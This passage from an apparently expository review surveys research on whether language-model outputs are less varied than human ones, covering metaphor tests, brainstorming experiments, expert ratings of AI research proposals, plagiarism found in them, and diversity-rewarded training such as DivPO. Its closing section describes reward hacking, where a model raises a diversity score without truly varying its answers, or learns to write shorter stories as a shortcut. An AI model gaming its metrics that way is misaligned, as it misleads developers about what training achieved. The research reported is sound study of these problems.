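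Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers for three prompts, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Thennal and Hatzel avoided this problem by using human stories from a writing forum. No comparable collection exists for Infinity-Chat.

A human baseline would show whether model outputs are less varied than the human writing they might replace. The baseline matters less to someone who wants an unusual metaphor, since comparing time to a river is equally unhelpful whether or not most people would have done the same.

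The two teams agree on much of what they measured. Schaeffer's team tested mostly newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, close to the original result. It also accepts that the river metaphor dominates. Jiang's team acknowledges that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation, that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that its study cannot identify the cause of the similarity. The study did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so its evidence about tuned models' outputs does not show what tuning changed.

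Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models on 25 dimensions and found that their outputs are similar in meaning but differ in form, a distinction that embedding similarity does not show. This finding fits the idea that varied wording can hide similar content, but the study compares models with each other and does not isolate the effect of tuning.

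Jiang's team does not appear to have published a direct reply, but it posted a revised version of its paper on 6 October 2026, a week after the re-evaluation appeared. In the revision, the team describes two visually prominent regions in the chart instead of two clusters, acknowledges that answers to different prompts are not a matched baseline, and presents changes to training as only part of the solution. The revision's main text and references do not mention the re-evaluation, so it is unclear whether the criticism prompted these changes.

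## Brainstormed ideas, judged singly and as a pool

Unlike the tests of metaphors, studies of brainstorming usually include human answers. In many, people also rate each idea on its own, so the results can show whether ratings fall when the pool of ideas becomes less varied.

### Stories written with help from GPT-4

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Almost nine in ten of those who could use GPT-4 did. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers could use AI.

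The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. It was 5.4% higher for writers who could get one idea and 8.1% higher for those who could get five. Most of the gain went to writers who had done badly on a test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible, and the highest scorers gained little. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups.

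Doshi and Hauser measured similarity within the pool by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. The paper also gives these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, which are percentages of the 8.10-point gap between the lowest and highest similarity scores among stories written without AI. That gap depends on the two most extreme stories, so one more unusual story could have widened it to 12 points and reduced the 10.7% to 7.3%.

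Later papers sometimes misread these percentages as rises in the similarity scores themselves, as Wan and Kalman (2025) do in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. If the average score was around 85, which is typical for this embedding model, the actual rise was about 1%.

Novelty ratings therefore rose while the diversity of the pool fell, which fits the claim that people who judge outputs one at a time cannot see repetition across them. But the drop in diversity was so small that someone who read all 293 stories might have missed it too.

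Wan and Kalman looked for the source of the narrowing. They sent GPT-4 30 similar requests for a story about an adventure on another planet, and the plots had an average similarity of 91.0. They then had GPT-4o write plots as ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes. Similarity was 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas. People with access to these plots wrote stories that were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone.

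This suggests that the original stories grew more alike because GPT-4 had offered everyone similar plots, not because AI help always reduces variety. However, the model and the request format changed along with the personas. GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as one long list, while the comparison plots came from separate requests to an older model. A list usually contains more variety than separate answers.

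### Four hundred product ideas

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from people with ideas a model produced on its own. In a 2021 course, before chatbots were common, MBA students had proposed products for college students costing up to $50. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write another 200, half from the same instructions and half after seeing six ideas that had scored well with students.

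College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100%. A separate panel rated how novel each idea was compared with other products they had seen. About 20 people answered each question for each idea.

| Measure | Students | GPT-4 without examples | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
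| Ideas among the 40 with the highest purchase intent | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Rated novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas (0 to 1) | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

People wanted the products GPT-4 proposed more than the students' products, although GPT-4's pool of ideas had much less variety. Better sales writing does not explain the preference, because purchase intent changed by less than one point when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style.

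Unlike Doshi and Hauser's readers, these raters found the AI ideas slightly less novel. People can therefore notice that an idea is conventional even when they see it alone, just as readers could sense predictable turns in Llama 3's stories. But these raters were comparing each idea with products on the market, not with the rest of GPT-4's pool.

Differences in wording could also have inflated the similarity gap. Students asked rhetorical questions, told personal anecdotes and used slang, while GPT-4 wrote in the style of a product catalogue. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in that catalogue style, at nearly the same length and without adding or dropping any features. The gap between students and GPT-4 fell from 0.193 to 0.154 for ideas written without examples, and from 0.207 to 0.186 for ideas written with them. Most of the gap was therefore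 not due to style, since about 80% of it remained in the first case and 90% in the second.

Claude had instructions to keep stock features when it rewrote the ideas, so shared words could still have raised the similarity of different products. For example, GPT-4's pool included a book holder and a chair that were both lightweight and foldable.

The main comparison probably understates how similar answers to different users are. GPT-4 wrote its ideas in batches of ten, with earlier ideas or summaries of them in its context, and for later batches the researchers told it not to repeat itself. A further test compared ideas GPT-4o wrote in such lists with ideas it wrote one per session. Diversity, defined as 1 minus the average similarity, was 0.68 for the lists, 0.45 for the separate sessions and 0.77 for the students' ideas.

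Asking for bolder ideas made the pool less diverse. After GPT-4o revised each of 100 ideas twice to make it bolder, the pool's diversity was only 0.58, partly because the revisions had added a scent to many of the products. A scented product may seem unusual on its own, but adding a scent to many products makes them more alike. Because the prompt asked for boldness, this result is not evidence that training taught the model to make its ideas look novel.

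Terwiesch, Meincke and Nave had reported a similar loss of diversity in a 2025 paper, *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. They reanalysed an experiment by Lee and Chung in which people used ChatGPT for everyday problems, such as thinking of a gift. They acknowledge that Lee and Chung designed the experiment to measure individual creativity rather than the diversity of a group. Because the participants worked with ChatGPT, the reanalysis is closer to Doshi and Hauser's study than to the comparison of students with GPT-4.

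### Different models, similar answers

Having team members use different chatbots may not keep their ideas from repeating. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to people and a range of models. The models did well, but their answers differed from one another much less than people's did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for similarities between models and for differences in how people and models structured their answers. They caution that results from a few creativity tests do not prove that models are homogeneous in all creative work.

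Mixing models worked better for the student products. A pool with 25 ideas from each of four companies' models scored 0.76 for diversity, statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.77. But GPT-4 Turbo alone also scored 0.76, and two of the other three models scored 0.75, so mixing added almost nothing over the best single model. The models had also written their ideas in long lists, so the result shows that a manager can assemble a varied collection, but not that four people who each ask a different chatbot for one idea will get four different ideas.

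### Whether embeddings exaggerate the gap

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that studies based on embeddings may have overstated the difference in diversity between people and models. People express the same idea in different words, which lowers their similarity scores, while models describe different ideas in the same words, which raises theirs. In one example, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

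To avoid the problem, they labelled ideas by content. They had 99 people propose ten fitness products each, one at a time, and ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions with the same task. GPT-4o then gave every idea one label on each of three dimensions: its fitness or health goal (9 categories), the psychological need it serves (9) and its product form (10). These 28 categories allow 810 combinations. For example, a portable dumbbell set for use on holiday is labelled as strength and muscle, convenience and access, and traditional equipment.

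The table shows the results for all ideas and for first ideas only. The last column gives the average number of categories covered by the first ideas of ten people or ten sessions.

| Source of ideas | Categories used (of 28) | Combinations used (of 810) | Categories in ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 89 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 63 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 68 | 4.2 |
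| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 27 | 208 | 14.1 |

The gap remained after the influence of wording was removed. People covered more than twice as many combinations as GPT-4o, and the two newer models covered fewer than GPT-4o.

Most of the repetition is in the first ideas. Ten ideas with identical labels would cover three categories, one for each dimension, and GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered only 4.2 categories. Ten users who each asked it for one fitness product would therefore have received much the same kind of product.

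Variety across users was low, but within a session GPT-4o's ideas were as varied as a person's. Both added about one new category with each further idea, and GPT-5.6 Sol added nearly as many. Nobody rated how varied the lists looked, so the study does not measure perceived diversity directly.

Deng and colleagues' evidence that embeddings exaggerate the diversity gap between people's ideas and GPT-4o's is mixed. They drew 100 samples of 100 ideas from each source, applied several measures to each sample, and divided each gap by the standard deviation of the scores across samples. The gap was 5.0 to 6.8 standard deviations on the three category-based measures and 16.4 on Doshi and Hauser's embedding measure, which is an idea's similarity to the average of the other ideas. But on the embedding measure that Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch had used, the gap was only 4.6, smaller than on any of the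 category-based measures.

Even the figure of 16.4 is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's score on that measure hardly changed from sample to sample, and dividing by its small standard deviation (0.12 points) produces a large result. The figure means that the measure separates the two groups very reliably, not that it makes the difference in their ideas look three times as big.

The figure of 4.6 comes from a measure that links any two ideas whose similarity exceeds 0.80 and treats each connected group as one concept. Two quite different ideas can therefore count as the same concept if a chain of similar ideas connects them. The result also depends on the size of the pool. GPT-4o had 86% unique concepts in samples of 100 ideas but only 48% in the full pool of 990, because each idea had more potential matches. For people, the figure stayed at about 99%.

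Labels also have weaknesses. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope are both smart equipment and would probably share a label for progress and mastery, so the taxonomy would also treat them as largely alike. A smart kettlebell and a smart dumbbell could get identical labels. A second model assigned the same label as GPT-4o about 77% of the time, but the ranking of people and default models was the same with either model's labels.

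Deng and colleagues attribute the lower diversity of models' ideas to two mechanisms. First, people each draw on their own knowledge, while every session with a model starts from the same knowledge. Second, early ideas constrain later ones in both people and models. The researchers tried to vary the starting points by giving each session a randomly chosen persona, such as a dairy farmer or a retired politician. This raised GPT-4o's number of combinations to 208, the same as for people, though each session explored a little less widely.

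In a second experiment, GPT-4o drafted ten short ideas in each session, revised them to be bolder and more different, and then wrote them out. When it was also given personas, it covered 240 combinations in 83 sessions, compared with 196 for 83 people. A similar procedure did not make people's ideas more varied. The researchers did not rate the quality of the ideas, so some of the extra variety may have come from products that nobody would want. The researchers suggest that preference tuning contributes to the repetition, but they did not compare models before and after tuning.

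Prompts can also improve single ideas without making the pool more diverse. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested five models with prompts based on established creativity methods, such as brainstorming and design thinking. They measured an idea's originality by how far its embedding lay from those of answers to plain prompts. Simple changes to the prompt raised this score, but the outputs of different models remained alike.

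### Whether the missing ideas are good ones

A narrower pool would do little harm if the missing ideas were bad. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they were, using three kinds of text: college admissions essays, unusual uses for a brick or a knife, and advice for a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work.

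They devised a score for how much a response adds to a pool, combining how far it lies from dense clusters of similar responses with how poorly it fits into any single cluster. For the brick, many answers involve building something or weighing something down. Breaking the brick up to make a dye is far from both clusters, while stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga falls between them. Human responses scored much higher than GPT-5-mini's on all three tasks, and for the brick they also scored higher than answers from a pool of 66 models.

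The researchers then scored each human response against 120 of GPT-5-mini's responses and no other human ones. If the ideas AI misses are mostly bad, human responses far from the AI's should do worse. The table shows how each outcome changed, in standard deviations, when this score rose by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Creativity of the essay (automatic score) | +0.33 |
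| Essay writer's SAT score (college entrance test) | +0.10 |
| Essay writer's college grades | +0.05 |
| Originality of the advice (people / automatic score) | +0.20 / +0.17 |
| Quality of the advice (people) | +0.02, not clearly above zero |
| Effectiveness of the advice (automatic score) | +0.04, not clearly above zero |
| Originality of uses for objects (people / automatic score) | +0.03 / +0.01, not clearly above zero |

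None of the nine outcomes got worse. But several of the gains were in creativity or originality, which are close to what the score measures, while the quality and effectiveness of the advice hardly changed. The essays also came only from enrolled college students, so admissions officers had already screened out many weak essays. The results show that ideas unlike the AI's are not generally worse, but not that they are better.

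Terwiesch and colleagues found that purchase intent for the students' product ideas fell by about 3 percentage points for every 0.1 of cosine distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea. Yet students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4 produced more desirable but familiar ideas, while students produced more novel but unpopular ones. A company that wants one safe product therefore loses little by using GPT-4's narrower pool, and one that wants something both new and desirable would do about equally well with either pool.

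Moon and colleagues also checked whether a high creativity score indicates that a response adds to the pool. Among human responses, it did. When the pool score rose by one standard deviation, the creativity score rose by 0.67 for essays, 0.45 for object uses and 0.54 for advice. Among AI responses, the changes were 0.05, −0.11 and 0.11. The link also disappeared in responses that people wrote with GPT-4.

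An evaluator who had learned from human writing that creative answers broaden the pool would therefore be misled by AI writing. This is some of the most direct evidence that judgements of single outputs can err systematically. But the creativity scores came from automatic judges trained to imitate people, and the essay judge was trained only on essays written before ChatGPT, so it may misjudge AI text. The AI responses were also more similar to one another, which by itself can weaken a measured link, as in the tests of reward models on answers of similar quality.

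### Uniform style and uniform ideas

Moon and colleagues connect this result with their earlier study of admissions essays, also from 2026. Essays written by AI or with its help received high creativity ratings and had varied wording, but expressed a narrower range of ideas. This matches the pattern in the second of the three claims. It also bears on the third, because the varied wording may have raised the ratings, but Moon and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings.

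A large study of writing style seems to have found the reverse. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish stories and research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT's release. Rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the collection. The content changed little, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

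That threshold is less strict than it looks, because the thirty separate story plots that Wan and Kalman got from GPT-4 had an average similarity of 0.91 with the same embedding model. A rewritten text that scores 0.95 probably kept its subject and main points, but it may have lost details.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked writing published since 2018. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity fell over time in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. Estimated AI use predicted later declines in the stories and abstracts but not in the news. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT and then fell faster, so AI cannot account for the whole decline there.

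The AI had a different task in each study. A model that writes an essay chooses the ideas, while one that polishes a text gets them from the writer. The studies also measured different properties, and wording can become more varied while complexity becomes more uniform. Similarly, Tulu 3's stories gained new word sequences while OLMo's style narrowed.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) separated the two uses of AI by having people write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and some thought of the metaphor themselves and had AI help only with the explanation. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

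| Writers | Alone | AI supplies ideas | AI refines explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The pool of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas and stayed about as varied when it only refined the explanations. Raters who saw single metaphors generally scored writers higher when AI had supplied the ideas, so individual writers had a reason to use AI in the way that narrowed the pool. Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern in a different kind of writing.

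When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the embeddings, similarity was 0.028 higher when AI had supplied the ideas than when people wrote alone, and 0.046 higher when AI had refined the explanations. The difference between the two increases was not significant. Dong and Yakura conclude that refinement keeps ideas varied but makes their expression more alike, which agrees with Sourati and colleagues. However, explanations have content as well as style, and the embeddings cannot show which of the two converged.

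The experiment also casts doubt on personas as a general remedy. Dong and Yakura gave three models each participant's age, education, first language and other details, and had them do the same metaphor-writing task. Each simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including those in which AI had supplied the ideas. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, after which the text became gibberish.

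### The size of the gap across datasets

Terwiesch and colleagues repeated their comparison with data from three earlier studies. Together with their own ideas, these made five datasets. The table shows the average similarity within each pool, with a range where the data include several prompting methods.

| Task | Model | People's ideas | Ideas written by or with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41–0.43 |
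| Problems to solve in a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45–0.64 |
| Solutions to those problems | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Consequences of unlikely events | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Unusual uses for objects | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Ideas within the AI pools were more alike in every comparison, and two other measures of diversity gave the same result. In a statistical model combining the datasets, the estimated difference in similarity was 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14). That estimate is smaller than the raw gap in four of the five datasets, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

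The gap was widest for business ideas about reuse and recycling and narrowest for uses of everyday objects. This may be due to the task or to the model, because only the study of everyday objects used GPT-3. Random personas also had inconsistent effects. They made GPT-4o's product ideas almost as varied as the students', but in the reuse and recycling data, prompts with a random persona produced more similar ideas than prompts without one.

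## Research proposals that experts rated as novel

Ordinary consumers rated GPT-4's product ideas. Researchers who review proposals in their own field know what others have already tried, so they may be harder to mislead. But they can still miss that a model gives many people the same proposal or that a proposal reuses a published method, and they can overrate a proposal that nobody has tested.

Only the first error concerns diversity directly. A system could produce a varied set of proposals with nothing new in them by copying 50 different papers. It could also suggest the same original method to 50 researchers, which would be new to each of them but leave the set of proposals with no variety.

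### A blind comparison with human researchers

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each had ten days to write one proposal for a new prompting method, a way of wording requests so that a model performs better. They chose from seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving computer code. For every human proposal, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. Si also picked a second set of 49 AI proposals by hand from the system's output.

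All the proposals followed one template, with sections such as the problem, method and experiments. A language model then edited them into a single style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the edited AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10.

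| Score | Human | AI, ranked by the system | AI, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI proposals' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. But the average AI proposal scored only between 5 and 6. On the review form, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that the difference was probably enough.

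The human proposals were not their authors' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were also about a third longer, which may have helped them, since the editing could not remove content.

Individual reviewers were unreliable too. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst proposals, the other half agreed with the choice 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement by the same measure was 66% and 72% for papers at two AI conferences.

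### Two hundred ideas out of four thousand

For each topic, Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas, far more than the reviewers saw. It had instructions not to repeat earlier titles, and half of the requests also included ten published papers to add variety.

The researchers turned each idea into an embedding and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates.

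That percentage depends on how many ideas the system generates. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used the same system to generate 500 ideas and kept 138, or 28%. If the two runs were comparable, the last 3,500 of the 4,000 ideas added about 60 new ones.

The test also missed some repetition. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have a model consider several possibilities at once and estimate its uncertainty from them, but their similarity was 0.77, so the test counted them as different ideas. It did count "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" as duplicates, with a similarity of 0.81. Both break a question into nested parts and rate the model's confidence in each.

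In other cases the test may have been too strict. It compared each idea with all earlier ones, including those already marked as duplicates, so chains of similar ideas could inflate the number of duplicates. The measure of unique concepts in brainstorming has the same problem. Without a human pool of similar size, nobody knows how many of 4,000 human ideas would have passed.

The reviewers could not have seen this repetition, however well they knew their field, because the researchers had removed the duplicates before choosing proposals for review. Each reviewer read two to seven proposals, including at least one by a person. Because the two AI sets overlapped, the reviewers together read only about 80 AI proposals, drawn from 28,000 initial ideas. On the review form, the researchers asked them to compare each proposal with published work, not with the system's other proposals.

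The novelty scores show that a system can be rated highly for novelty even when most of what it generates is repetition. They don't show that experts misjudged the variety of the pool, because the experts never saw it.

The repetition would matter more if many researchers used such a system separately. Suppose it produced 200 different ideas with equal frequency and 17 researchers each took one. There would be a just over 50% chance that at least two of them had the same idea. The chance would probably be higher in practice, because some ideas are more common than others and separate users would not give the model a list of titles to avoid.

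### Experts told to look for a source

Gupta and Pruthi tested whether experts also overlook copying. They collected 50 AI-generated research documents, most of them from Si and colleagues' system, and had 13 experts examine them. They told the experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to search for the source. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 5 meant that the method matched an existing one step for step, and a 4 meant that it borrowed heavily from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the people who wrote the suspected sources to check the claims.

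The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of the total). According to Gupta and Pruthi's published abstract, another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. The experts judged only two documents completely novel.

The earlier reviewers had a different task. Si and colleagues asked them how creative an idea was and how much it differed from existing work, and encouraged them to search online. The reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence against an idea's novelty. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to look for a match in existing work and often spent more than an hour on one document. Most of these experts could also choose the three documents closest to their expertise from a set of five.

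In their answers to peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compared this approach to looking for bugs in code, where someone who expects bugs will find more of them and others can then check whether they are real. But the extra time or the better match of expertise, as well as the instructions, could explain the higher detection rate.

The study also lacked a control group of human proposals. When a peer reviewer objected, Gupta and Pruthi analysed existing reviews of human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Between 0.8% and 6.3% of the papers had drawn similarly serious complaints. But the conference reviewers had not been told to presume plagiarism, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instructions from a real difference between AI and human work.

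The 24% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%, because it comes from only 50 documents. Ten of the 50 were published examples of AI-generated research that Gupta had already examined during early exploration, finding heavy overlap in six. If the source authors confirmed all six, the rate among the other 40 documents was 15%.

Even with these limits, the confirmed cases show that the system's safeguards were weak. The system compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it found and discarded any that matched one. Together with a feasibility check, this removed only about 1% of proposals. Si and colleagues checked the human proposals by hand and excluded one of the original 50 because it was essentially a paraphrase of an existing abstract.

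The main difficulty in detecting copied proposals seems to be finding the source. Gupta and Pruthi had a system based on GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one paper. Automatic detectors did not identify the copying reliably unless the researchers supplied the original paper. Unfamiliar names may make the search harder for people too, since a keyword search won't find a known method under a new name. A single proposal would then present old content in new wording, but the study did not test whether the names misled reviewers.

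These results don't overturn the finding that experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, because Si and colleagues used the same review form for both. To test whether AI proposals would still be rated as more novel after a closer search for sources, the same experts would have to search for sources in both kinds of proposal without knowing which was which. Si and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, although Gupta and Pruthi thank Si for answering their questions. The developers of the AI Scientist, another system whose output Gupta and Pruthi examined, argued that many of the missing citations were the kind that human authors commonly omit.

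Gupta and Pruthi also compared the variety of AI-generated and human papers on the same topics. The AI titles were less varied than the human ones. For titles and abstracts together, the embeddings of the AI texts were spread 0.81 times as widely as those of the human texts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 times as widely for GPT-4o. Comparing one model with many human authors is the relevant comparison for a field in which many researchers might start taking their ideas from the same model, although a peer reviewer called it unfair.

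### Carrying out the proposals

An original proposal can still fail when someone carries it out. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals from the first study, 19 by people and 24 by the AI system. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned a proposal, without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written it. They worked for an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where each proposal came from.

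| Score (1 to 10) | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI proposals' scores fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on all four measures. The human proposals' scores changed by less than 0.1, except for the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The difference in score changes between the two groups was statistically significant on every measure. The AI proposals ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but the gaps were not significant when the researchers counted each project once. The study is therefore evidence that experts had overrated the AI proposals more than the human ones, but it does not establish that the human proposals were better.

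The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. The second group could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons with other methods and high computing requirements. Changes to the proposals explain little of the decline. The researchers who did the work could alter details of the experiments but not the proposed method. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions.

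The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because a method does not become less original when it fails. The second panel spent longer on each review, 53 minutes on average, and may have recognised more earlier work. Disappointing results may also have lowered reviewers' opinions of other qualities, including novelty, which had correlated at 0.72 with excitement in the first study. It is less likely that the second panel was stricter overall, since novelty scores for human projects hardly changed.

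None of these scores measures variety, but the titles suggest some repetition even among selected proposals. The paper's main text names ten AI proposals. Three of their titles start with "Adaptive", and two contain "Pivot Prompting". Someone who read only one of these titles would have no reason to think it formulaic.

### Newer models and automatic judges

Both expert studies by Si and colleagues used proposals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. No one appears to have published a repeat of the blind comparison with 2026 models. Much of the newer research tests whether language models can replace the expert reviewers. In 2024, the best automatic judge Si and colleagues tried matched the experts' ranking 53% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other.

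More recent LLM judges also have trouble assessing novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions from recent papers. LLM judges consistently rated the models' questions as highly novel and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons, but human experts disagreed. Many of the models' questions were narrow or closely tied to their source material, and the judges often missed these problems unless the researchers asked about them explicitly.

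This differs from the 2024 result, in which the experts themselves rated AI proposals as more novel. But the two studies are hard to compare because a research question leaves out the method and planned experiments, which may have impressed the earlier reviewers.

A high novelty score from a language model is weak evidence that an idea is new, even when the model is given related papers. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), language models rated each idea on a five-level scale with related papers in hand. They mostly chose the third and fourth levels and avoided calling an idea "not novel", because they kept finding some aspect to count as new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six judge models and found that their verdicts were highly unstable when the researchers varied the prompt, the format of the ideas and other design choices.

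Two other studies compared whole pools of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether the mix of ideas that models generate resembles the mix in human-written papers. This comparison can show that the two mixes differ, but a difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models' ideas are less diverse.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested ten models on 15 topics, with and without published papers in the prompt. Newer Gemma and Qwen models produced more varied ideas than older ones when the prompt contained no papers, but the difference was small when it did. The 5% that Si and colleagues measured in 2024 may therefore understate the variety some current models can produce.

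## Models trained to score well on diversity

Claude received no reward for varying its research proposals. Some developers do reward variety during training, which makes it easier to test whether models learn to appear more varied than they are. The reward depends on a program that scores how varied the answers are, and every available metric is imperfect. A model can therefore sometimes raise its score without making its answers more varied, which researchers call reward hacking.

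### Preferring the rarer of two good answers

Ordinary DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one with a high reward and one with a low reward. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only how developers select the pairs. Their method, DivPO, has five steps for each training prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers (100 per prompt in one experiment).
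2. A reward model scores each answer.
3. A threshold, ρ, defines a good group and a bad group. If ρ is 25%, the good answers are those in the top quarter of the range of scores, and the bad answers are those in the bottom quarter.
4. A diversity measure picks the most unusual good answer and the most typical bad answer.
5. DPO trains the model to prefer the unusual good answer to the typical bad one.

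Suppose a model writes a pool of jokes scored from 2 to 10, and jokes that score at least 8 count as good. Two scarecrow jokes score 10 and 9, and a lighthouse joke scores 8. Ordinary DPO would use the 10-point scarecrow joke as the preferred answer, but DivPO would use the lighthouse joke because it is the good joke least like the others. Unlike an ordinary preference label, DivPO's label therefore depends on the model's other answers.

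The researchers tried three diversity measures: how improbable an answer is under the model, how rare its words are in the pool, and an LLM judge's choice. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They collected 10,000 answers after training and counted the different names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid answers. DivPO raised this share by up to 30% over the original model and up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO. The paper also reports a 74.6% increase in the diversity of stories, with little change in how often a judge preferred them.

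The first result is hard to explain as merely apparent diversity, because a different city is a different answer, although an invented city would also have counted, since the validity check covered only the format. The evidence about stories is less clear. In one story task, the model wrote only five keywords for each title, and these could differ without the plot being new. The researchers measured variety with compression, unique words and entropy.

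DivPO can also train a model to write shorter responses. *Diverse, not Short* applied DivPO's selection rule to five-sentence stories, with entropy as the diversity measure, and the preferred stories averaged 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Entropy and the reward model's quality score both tended to fall as stories got longer, so both criteria favoured shorter stories.

To correct this, the researchers had the model write each story twice, with instructions to avoid repetition the second time. They kept a pair only if the second version scored higher for both quality and diversity, had at least the median quality of the first versions, and differed in length by no more than five words. The average difference in length then fell to 1.35 words. For every method, they trained on the 3,000 pairs with the largest gain in entropy, which may have exaggerated DivPO's preference for short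 stories. The model also learned the shortcut from its training data, rather than discovering how to game a reward.

### Swapped openings, synonyms and padding

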